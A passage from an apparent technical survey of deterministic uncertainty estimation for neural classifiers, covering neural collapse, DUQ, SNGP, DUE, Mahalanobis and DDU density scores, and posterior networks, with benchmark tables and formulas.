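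Classification training also works against the lower limit, through a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) describes it as appearing late in training, when the training error has stopped improving but the loss is still falling. The feature vectors of each class contract around the class mean, and the means spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. The output weights line up with the means, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

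Two photographs of different dogs may be far apart in pixels, yet neural collapse gives them nearly the same features. A strict lower limit on the distance between their features would prevent this, which may be why strict limits reduce accuracy. But neural collapse does not necessarily cause feature collapse, because a network trained on dogs and cats could map each class to a single point and still map mice elsewhere.

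Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of encouraging the contraction during training. Ray trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, an additional training term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. Ray based the OOD score mainly on the distance to the nearest class centre.

| Centre loss | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100, 50 unrelated classes | Random noise | Average AUROC |
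|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With | 93.4% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Centre loss made detection worse on all three sets while slightly improving accuracy, but each row comes from a single training run. Over five runs with centre loss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a gap of 0.012 between two runs could easily arise by chance. However, the run without centre loss beat the best of those five, which reached 0.945. The score also passed through a small network trained on other SVHN images and noise, so the test does not completely isolate the features.

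Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for OOD inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Ray's own measurements, in which centre loss raised the ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5. Ray also suggests that contraction distorts the estimate of feature spread that the distance score depends on. This seems more plausible, although Ray did not test it separately.

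### Keeping information without preserving distance

Postels and colleagues describe several alternatives that make the features retain information about the input without requiring them to preserve distances. Reconstruction training adds a decoder that must rebuild the image from the features, so they must contain more than the class. Contrastive training requires the features to distinguish individual images, even those of the same class. Invertible networks keep all information about the input until the final classification step, but they use much more memory and can be difficult to train.

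Retaining information is not enough for a distance score, because a network can encode a large difference between two inputs as a tiny difference between their features. Reconstruction and contrastive losses also act only on the training images. If those images are all dogs and cats, the network may give a mouse the same features as a cat, even when the decoder rebuilds every training image perfectly.

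Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, drop the distance constraint and add a layer of trainable reference vectors, called prototypes. The layer replaces each feature vector with its cosine similarities to the prototypes. Extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes different from one another and stop an input from relying on just one. The layer works with any architecture. Zhang and colleagues report better OOD detection than earlier single-pass methods.

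Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They cite a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small upper limit on stretching concentrate around their mean, and conclude that small limits increase feature collapse. But halving every feature also concentrates the outputs, without changing the relative distances between them. Their proof of distance preservation establishes only an upper limit, which does not prevent collapse. The new layer also introduces some collapse, because cosine similarity is the same for feature vectors that differ only in length.

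Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network unchanged and take the features from an earlier layer, before the collapse. For every layer, they compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes, which falls towards zero under neural collapse. They also compute the accuracy of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those where the share is above 0.2, compress its output and fit a Gaussian process or a similar model to the result.

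This method, called probabilistic skip connections, needs no retraining and no residual connections. With it, a VGG-16 performed as well as an 18-layer residual network trained with spectral normalisation. The selection rule uses neural collapse among familiar classes as an indirect sign of feature collapse, but a layer can keep plenty of variation among dogs and still confuse mice with cats. Ray also found a benefit from earlier layers. Combining features from a middle and a late layer gave an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.927 for the late layer alone, though this difference too is within the variation between training runs.

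## Distance-aware output layers: class centroids and Gaussian processes

A feature extractor that preserves distances is of little use if the output layer doesn't use them. DUQ, SNGP and DUE therefore replace the ordinary output layer with one whose confidence falls as an input's features get farther from those of the training data.

### Why a linear output layer becomes overconfident

An ordinary output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. This difference is proportional to the features' distance from the decision boundary, the surface on which both classes are equally likely, so distance from the training data does not affect the probabilities.

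Suppose two classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), as in the earlier example, but the feature extractor leaves every point unchanged. The logit for the second class is twice the horizontal coordinate.

| Point | Logit | Probability of the second class |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the centre of the second class | 4 | 0.98 |
| (2, 50), far from all data | 4 | 0.98 |
| (20, 0), far from all data | 40 | above 0.999999 |

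The layer is more confident at (20, 0) than at the centre of the class. Training favours large logits at the training points, and a linear function that rises from the boundary to those points keeps rising beyond them.

A common way to calibrate a classifier is to divide all its logits by a constant. Hein and colleagues note that this does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, because confidence still tends to 1 as inputs move further away. They also calculated how quickly confidence falls in a radial basis function network, where each training point's influence shrinks exponentially with squared distance. With ten classes and plausible settings, every class probability is between 9% and 11% once an input is 2.64 units from the nearest training point.

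Ensembles of ordinary networks can share their members' overconfidence. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on two flat, oval clusters, and the ensemble was confident about a third cluster far from both. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses a single network with an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far enough from the data. This guarantee applies in the limit of large distance, so it may not help at moderate distances.

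### A definition of distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the entropy of its prediction, depends on the input only through its average distance from the training data:

$$u(x)=v\big(d(x)\big),\qquad d(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|x-x'\|^2$$

Here x′ ranges over the training inputs and v is a monotonic function.

They motivate this goal with a worst-case argument. Outside the region covered by the training data, any labels are possible, so giving every class equal probability minimizes the worst-case loss. The best overall prediction mixes the learned probabilities with equal ones, weighted by the chance that the input comes from the covered region. A model must therefore estimate that chance, but the argument does not prove that the estimate must use distance.

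Taken literally, the definition can make a model most certain where it has no data. If the training data form two tight clusters at −10 and 10 on a line, the average squared distance to the data is 100 from the empty midpoint but 200 from either cluster, so uncertainty that grows with this average is lowest at the midpoint. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), an extended journal version of the SNGP paper, drops the square, which makes the average distance 10 from both the midpoint and either cluster. In practice, the scores of all three methods depend mainly on the nearest reference points, which is more sensible.

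### DUQ: distance to the nearest centroid

DUQ stands for deterministic uncertainty quantification. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, based it on the radial basis function networks of the 1990s, which had fallen out of use because they were hard to train. For each class c, a learned matrix $W_c$ converts the feature vector f(x) into n numbers. DUQ compares these with the class's centroid $e_c$, a stored point that represents the class:

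$$K_c=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ. With σ = 0.1, a typical gap of 0.1 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, 0.2 gives 0.14, and 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats the input as uncertain if that score is low. The scores don't have to sum to 1, so an unfamiliar input can score near 0 for every class.

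The training loss pushes the score towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. Older networks of this kind had unstable centroids, so DUQ makes each centroid a moving average of its class's converted features, giving the latest minibatch (the small group of examples used in one training step) 0.1% to 1% of the weight. The loss still tends to push the centroids ever further apart, so van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large network weights. A gradient penalty discourages feature collapse.

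DUQ's score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the loss is lowest when both class scores are 0.5. An unfamiliar input can also have a highest score of 0.5 if it lies at the right distance from a single centroid, so DUQ assigns both inputs the same uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues therefore use the score as a measure of total uncertainty.

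In the main experiments, DUQ detected OOD images as follows. The AUROC figures for the ensemble are for five networks.

| Trained on | Tested against | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Ordinary network | 92.4% | 0.843 |
| | | DUQ | 92.4% | 0.955 |
| | | Ensemble | 93.6% | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Ordinary network | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| | | DUQ | 93.2% | 0.927 |
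| | | Ensemble | 95.2% | 0.933 |

DUQ was far better than the ensemble on the clothing images and about equal to it on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight of the gradient penalty by checking how well the score detected wrong predictions on in-distribution images, so they needed no OOD images. Without the penalty, the AUROC fell to 0.861, below that of the ordinary network.

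DUQ saves computation only at prediction time, when it was about four times as fast as the ensemble and 25% slower than one ordinary network. In training, one pass through the data took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for the ensemble and 21 for the ordinary network.

DUQ is hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a 50-layer residual network with DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. It suggests that the gradient penalty was the cause, and reports that training succeeded with spectral normalisation and carefully chosen settings. Even then, DUQ's detection score against SVHN was 88.7 ± 6.3 out of 100, compared with 89.6 ± 1.6 for the density method DDU. However, Liu and colleagues had already trained a DUQ network on CIFAR-100 to 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an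 ordinary network.

The output layer's size may contribute. With features and centroids of length 512, each class's matrix has about 262,000 weights, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes need about 262 million. With more classes, each minibatch also contains fewer examples per class, so each centroid is computed from fewer recent examples.

### What a Gaussian process adds

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. As an output layer, it gives each input's logit a mean and a variance instead of a single value. It uses a kernel to measure the similarity between two feature vectors. In SNGP, the kernel is $k(h,h')=\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. Before training, every logit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each training example shifts the mean and reduces the variance for inputs with similar features.

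The table shows the effect of a single training example with a target value of 4 and a noise variance of 0.1. The variance at similarity k is $1-k^2/1.1$.

| Distance from the example | Similarity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Far from the example, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1. A logit of 0 gives both classes a probability of one half, so the mean alone avoids the overconfidence of a linear layer.

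The variance also depends on the number of examples. Increasing the number of examples at the same point from one to ten reduces the variance there from 0.09 to 0.01. This is the main difference from an evidential network's evidence value. Doubling the training data nearly halves the Gaussian process's variance at a training point but leaves the best evidence value unchanged. In regression with fixed features, the variance depends only on the noise level and where the training examples lie, not on their labels.

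An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For 50,000 images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP and DUE use different approximations to avoid inverting this matrix.

### SNGP: random features and a variance for each input

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, approximates the kernel with random Fourier features. It multiplies the feature vector h by a matrix W of random Gaussian numbers, adds a vector b of random angles and takes cosines:

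$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\;\cos(Wh+b)$$

W and b stay fixed after the initial draw. For one random row w and angle b, the product $2\cos(w\cdot h+b)\cos(w\cdot h'+b)$ equals $\cos(w\cdot(h-h'))$ plus a term that averages to zero over the angles. Averaging the first term over Gaussian rows gives exactly the kernel $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. The dot product of two random-feature vectors therefore approximates this kernel. With the D = 1,024 that Liu and colleagues use, the typical error is about 0.03 or less.

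The logit is now a weighted sum φ·β, so the only unknowns in the output layer are the D weights in β, which the network learns by ordinary training. The Laplace approximation then describes the remaining uncertainty about β as a Gaussian centred on the learned values. For two classes, its covariance matrix Σ follows from

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

where i runs over the training examples, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example i, and τ sets how tightly the initial assumptions confine β. Every example reduces the variance in the direction of its own features. Computing the sum takes one pass through the data at the end of training.

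For a new input, SNGP proceeds as follows:

1. Run the input through the feature extractor to get h, and compute φ(h).
2. Compute the mean logit, φ·β.
3. Compute the variance, φᵀΣφ.
4. Divide the logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi/8\times\text{variance}}$ and convert the result to a probability.

The last step approximates the average probability over the logit's Gaussian distribution. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is 0. If the variance is 20, the divisor is √(1 + 20π/8), or 2.98, and the adjusted logit of 1.34 gives a probability of 0.79. A variance of 100 lowers the probability to 0.65. For two classes, the adjustment moves the probability towards one half but does not change the predicted class.

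The variance depends on the network's confidence in each training example as well as on the number of examples, because each example's contribution is weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$. This weight is 0.25 for an example to which the network assigns probability 0.5 and about 0.001 for one that it classifies with probability 0.999. About 250 of the confident examples reduce the variance as much as one ambiguous example with the same features. In the 2020 version, the matrix was also a moving average over minibatches, so the scale of its entries depended on the minibatch and not on the amount of training data. The journal version sums the contributions of all examples, as in the formula.

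The scale of the variance also has to be set. With the 2020 settings, the variance cannot rise much above 1, and a variance of 1 lowers a probability of 0.98 only to 0.97. The journal version adds a kernel amplitude, which scales the variance and is set to the value that best fits held-out familiar data. SNGP's level of uncertainty far from the data is therefore extrapolated from familiar inputs. The amplitude had little effect on OOD detection, which depends only on how inputs are ranked by uncertainty.

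The table gives the journal version's AUROC for OOD detection, with the top class probability as the score. Besides images, Liu and colleagues tested on requests to a chatbot with 150 services, where the OOD inputs were requests that none of them could handle. They also tested on DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria, with sequences from 60 other classes as the OOD inputs.

| Trained on | Tested against | Ordinary network | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
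|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Chatbot requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting street numbers (SVHN), which look very different from the training photographs, but worse at detecting similar photographs of other objects. Combining ten SNGP networks worked better than either method on CIFAR-10 (0.967 against SVHN and 0.920 against CIFAR-100), which suggests that distance from the training data and disagreement between networks provide partly different information.

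On images, nearly all the improvement over the ordinary network comes from the Gaussian process layer. Spectral normalisation adds nothing on CIFAR-10, although it improved detection there in the 2020 experiments. Those experiments used a different score, based on the absolute size of the logits, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Spectral normalisation clearly helps with the chatbot requests.

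SNGP's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network but below the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, SNGP reached 95.7%, the ordinary network 95.8% and the ensemble 96.4%. On ImageNet, the figures were 76.1%, 76.2% and 77.9%, respectively. In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per prediction on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for the ensemble of ten.

### DUE: a Gaussian process with inducing points

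van Amersfoort and colleagues object that, with random features, the variance shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, even where there are no data. A model with 1,024 weights has only 1,024 directions to learn. Suppose that τ is 1 and that an unfamiliar input differs from the training data mainly along a direction in which the training features have an average squared size of only 0.0001. In regression with unit noise, the variance in this direction is 1/(1 + 0.0001N) after N examples, which is 0.91 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. An exact Gaussian process corresponds to infinitely many random features, so enough directions always remain unlearned.

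They demonstrated this on a one-dimensional curve with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with a thousand training points but almost vanished with a million, while DUE's was similar in both cases. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues show a similar curve where random features closely match an exact Gaussian process but the inducing-point approximation gives a wrong mean in the gap. They add that newer versions of that approximation may fix this. Neither example shows which approximation is better for images.

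DUE, short for deterministic uncertainty estimation, summarises the training set with a small number of inducing points. Each is a location in feature space together with a Gaussian estimate of the function's value there. A new input's mean and variance depend on its similarity to these points. With one inducing point whose value has variance s, the variance at similarity k is

$$1-k^2+k^2 s$$

Near the point, the variance is close to s, which training data can make small. Far from it, k is almost 0 and the variance returns to 1, no matter how large the training set is.

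DUE initialises its inducing points by running 1,000 random training examples through the feature extractor, clustering the resulting features and placing one point at the centre of each cluster. Training then adjusts the inducing points and the feature extractor together. The training objective favours a good fit to the labels and penalises estimates that differ from the initial Gaussian process. Because this objective encourages feature collapse, DUE uses a residual network with spectral normalisation.

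Ten inducing points are enough for DUE on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 did not improve accuracy. The features of each class form a cluster, so in this case DUE resembles DUQ, with about one reference point per class. The next table shows DUE's results with SVHN as the OOD set. Training time is relative to the ordinary network.

| Method | Training time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
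| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

DUE comes close to the ensemble in a fifth of the training time, with slightly lower accuracy. Its lead over SNGP is less certain, because the journal version of SNGP reached 0.960 with the same type of network on the same pair of datasets, though with a different score.

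Unlike DUQ, whose loss requires classes, DUE also works for regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it by estimating how much a treatment would change each person's outcome, using about 750 records based on the Infant Health and Development Program. A good estimate requires data on similar people who did and didn't receive the treatment, and high uncertainty can show that one of these groups is missing. DUE predicts the outcomes with and without treatment jointly, so it can calculate the variance of their difference, accounting for any errors the two predictions share. An evidential regression network has no output for these shared errors.

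In the test, the model referred its most uncertain cases to an expert, and the table gives the root mean squared error on the rest. The harder version of the dataset has a shift between the training and test groups.

| Dataset | Method | Random referral | Referral by uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10% referred | DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 47% |
| | Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 33% |
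| Shifted, 50% referred | DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 36% |
| | Ensemble of five | 1.74 | 1.19 | 32% |

DUE has the lower error even with random referral, so part of its advantage comes from better predictions. Its uncertainty estimates also appear to identify difficult cases better, especially on the standard dataset.

### Dependence on the features

SNGP and DUE calculate variance from the training data once the features are fixed. If a network trained on dogs and cats gives a mouse the same features as a cat, every additional cat photograph lowers the variance for the mouse, making the network more confident in its wrong prediction.

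The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about the feature extractor. Several extractors might fit the training data equally well. An ensemble samples some of them, while SNGP and DUE use only one. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation of single-pass distance methods.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests uncertainty scores more directly than OOD detection does, by comparing them with a known epistemic error. The correlation between the scores and this error was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which DUE builds on. Both methods put a Gaussian process on learned features, but only the SNGP version used spectral normalisation. Their output layers also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features.

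Recent applications mostly keep the original designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trains SNGP on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques, and finds higher entropy on images from other datasets. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) applies a version of SNGP with an extra noise term in the logits to a problem in accelerator physics. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model similar to DUE to estimate how much an agent would learn from each possible action. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) extends DUE's constrained kernel to models with many related outputs.

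*Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) reduces the dependence on learned features. It adds a Gaussian process to an already trained neural operator, a network that maps one function to another, such as the input of a physical simulation to its solution. The kernel multiplies the similarities of two inputs in spatial position, input function and the network's internal features. If the features are identical but the input functions have a similarity of 0.1, the product is at most 0.1, so feature collapse alone cannot make the inputs look alike. The method compares the input functions directly, which is reasonable for physical quantities but would bring back the problem of pixel distance for photographs.

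## Density in feature space: Gaussian fits and posterior networks

Density methods estimate how common an input's feature vector was in training and treat a rare one as a sign that the model's prediction is uncertain. Like distance-aware output layers, they depend on a feature extractor that keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. The simplest ones work with any already trained classifier.

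### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted Gaussians to the features of trained image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a centre in units of the data's own spread. Suppose a class's features have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A point 2 units to the right of the centre is one standard deviation away, while a point 2 units above the centre is four standard deviations away.

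The score takes the class with the closest centre:

$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Here f(x) is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how features vary around their class averages. Apart from a factor of 2 and a constant, M(x) is the log density of the closest class's Gaussian.

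Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussian shape with a known result. If every class's features follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Other feature distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer, which is better support for the Gaussian shape.

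The paper also adds two steps to the method. The first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones more clearly. The second combines scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression on validation data. The table shows results for a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. The last column is the share of SVHN images detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

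| Score | AUROC | SVHN detected |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.939 | 55% |
| With shifted pixels | 0.983 | 92% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| With both | 0.991 | 96% |

The additions account for more of the improvement than the basic score does. Shifting the pixels requires a gradient and another forward pass, so the best version is not strictly single-pass.

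### DDU: a Gaussian for each class

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that the basic score needed these additions because nothing protected the features from collapse. Their method, DDU, constrains the feature extractor instead:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. Run the training set through the network once, and compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of each class.
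3. For a new input with feature vector z, compute the density $q(z)=\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $N_c$ of the N training examples belong to class c.
4. If the density is below a threshold chosen from the training data, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the class probabilities. Otherwise, use their entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Each class now has its own covariance matrix. If one class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction and another has 2, a point 1 unit from both centres in that direction is ten standard deviations from the first and half a standard deviation from the second. With a shared matrix, the two distances would be equal.

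Mukhoti and colleagues also made two changes to the network to preserve more information. Shortcut connections that halve the resolution now average each block of four pixels instead of keeping only one. The activation function multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

### Why softmax entropy cannot measure both

Mukhoti and colleagues argue against the simpler method of using softmax entropy for both kinds of uncertainty. They reason from how an ensemble works. Suppose every member returns (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous digit, while for an unfamiliar image half return (0.99, 0.01) and half return (0.01, 0.99). The ensemble's total entropy is the same for both inputs, but each member's entropy is 0.69 nats for the digit and only 0.06 for the image. Any one of these networks, used alone, would therefore assign lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar image than to the digit.

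More generally, if an ensemble assigns one of two inputs clearly more epistemic uncertainty but about the same total uncertainty, at least one member must have lower entropy for that input than for the other. The theorem does not imply that every network fails in this way. Softmax entropy can still detect unfamiliar images well if the familiar classes hardly overlap, as in the first tests of prior networks.

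The Gaussians are not a good replacement for the softmax layer either, so DDU uses them only for density and keeps the softmax for predictions. They can supply class probabilities through Bayes' rule, but they are fitted to model the features, which is a different objective from predicting the label. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as accurate as the softmax (95.9% against 96.0%), but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the softmax.

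To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST. They used a generative network to blend pairs of MNIST digits into 60,000 ambiguous training images, and drew several labels for each from an ensemble's class probabilities. They mixed these images with the same number of ordinary digits. The OOD images were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
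|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| 18-layer residual network with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy performs about the same in all three networks because it is high for the ambiguous digits as well as for many pictures of clothing. Density works almost perfectly, but only with the constrained features. The dataset probably makes the separation easier than it would be in practice, because Mukhoti and colleagues built it by using an ensemble's mutual information to filter out meaningless blended images. The ambiguous digits that remain therefore tend to have low epistemic uncertainty.

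### DDU against ensembles

The table gives AUROC for the main OOD tests, which used a wide residual network, averaged over 25 runs. The ensemble has five networks, and its score is either the entropy of the average prediction or the mutual information.

| Trained on | Tested against | Softmax entropy | Density, no spectral normalisation | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
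| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.828 |

DDU matches the ensemble in most rows and is far ahead in one, although the ensemble classifies better (82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100). Spectral normalisation makes no difference to density in the fourth row, but in the last row density without it does worse than plain softmax entropy. It also improves softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854 in the fourth row, so part of DDU's lead over the ordinary network there comes from spectral normalisation rather than the Gaussians.

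Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well DDU distinguishes ImageNet, the familiar data, from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to be hard to detect as unfamiliar. On a 50-layer residual network, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.555 for an ensemble of three. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored 0.517 and the ensemble 0.566.

Active learning gives a more practical test of epistemic uncertainty. The model starts with a few labelled examples, repeatedly requests labels for the inputs it is most uncertain about, and retrains. Labels for ambiguous inputs improve the model little, so a good uncertainty score should rank them low. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 MNIST digits and added five at a time. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while an ensemble of three using mutual information needed 155 and softmax entropy needed 245. DDU took a third of the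 ensemble's training time.

They then made the pool of unlabelled images much harder, with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the network using softmax entropy never got much above 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information both clearly outperformed SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16.

### Posterior networks: densities as pseudo-counts

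DDU's density is a relative frequency. If the features stay fixed, doubling the training set leaves the fitted Gaussians almost unchanged, although the learner now has twice as much evidence. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, multiply the density by the number of training examples, and use the result to set the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z\mid c)$$

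The 1 is a flat prior, and $N_c\,p(z\mid c)$ is the pseudo-count for class c. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples. If the density at some feature vector is 0.01, the pseudo-count is 50 and the concentration is 51. With ten classes and no evidence for the other nine, the predicted probability of this class is 51/60, or 0.85. At a density of 0.000001, the pseudo-count is 0.005, so the output is almost exactly the prior, with a probability of about 0.10 for each class.

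The densities come from normalising flows. A flow is a chain of invertible transformations that converts a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, into a more complicated one. To find the density at a feature vector, the model runs the chain backwards, evaluates the simple density at the resulting point and corrects for how much the transformations stretched or compressed the space around it. Charpentier and colleagues use one flow per class. Their preferred type, the radial flow, expands or contracts space around a chosen point and adds only about 80 parameters per class.

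Every density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-counts over the whole feature space integrate to the size of the training set. Raising the density near the training data therefore lowers it elsewhere. An ordinary evidential network has no such limit, so it can output any amount of evidence for an unfamiliar input.

The pseudo-counts are still not real counts, because density depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature in a six-dimensional space multiplies the density by 2⁶, or 64, which would turn a pseudo-count of 50 into 3,200 without any new data. Batch normalisation after the encoder fixes the overall scale of each feature, but training can raise the density by pulling each class into a tighter cluster.

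### The loss and the first results

The encoder, which serves as the feature extractor, and the flows train together on the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[-\ln \pi_y\big]-\lambda\,H\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big)$$

The first term is the expected cross-entropy for the correct class y, which equals $\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_y)$. In the example it is 0.16 at the dense point and 2.82 at the sparse one. More evidence for the correct class always lowers this term, while the entropy term favours a wide Dirichlet. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to only 10⁻⁵ and report that the results depend little on its value.

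The negative entropy equals the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet up to a constant, so it resembles the penalty in evidential classification, except that it also penalizes evidence for the correct class. Shen and colleagues show that the best total concentration under this loss depends on λ and not on the number of training examples, which conflicts with interpreting the outputs as counts.

One experiment used measurements from electric motors and left two classes out of training. The AUPR for detecting those classes was 0.887 with radial flows, 0.506 for an ensemble and 0.381 for a reverse-KL prior network. Without the flows, the AUPR fell to 0.312, but accuracy also fell from 98% to 55%, so that comparison does not isolate the flows' effect on uncertainty.

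On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, and with SVHN as the OOD test set, Posterior Network had an AUPR of 0.777, compared with 0.536 for dropout and 0.494 for the prior network. The prior network was a weak baseline. Its only OOD training data was random noise, and it classified 64.8% of images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% with the same architecture and CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicting results to batch normalisation, which made reverse-KL prior networks worse at detecting OOD images.

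In another test, the images had pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Posterior Network detected these images almost perfectly and the baselines did not. A simple check on the range of pixel values would also catch them.

### Natural Posterior Network: classes, real values and counts

*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other kinds of prediction. It uses a single flow for all inputs, while Posterior Network uses one per class. The taxonomy by Shen and colleagues mistakenly swaps the two.

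A linear layer predicts a set of averages χ, such as class probabilities, and the flow supplies one pseudo-count n. The model then combines them with a fixed prior:

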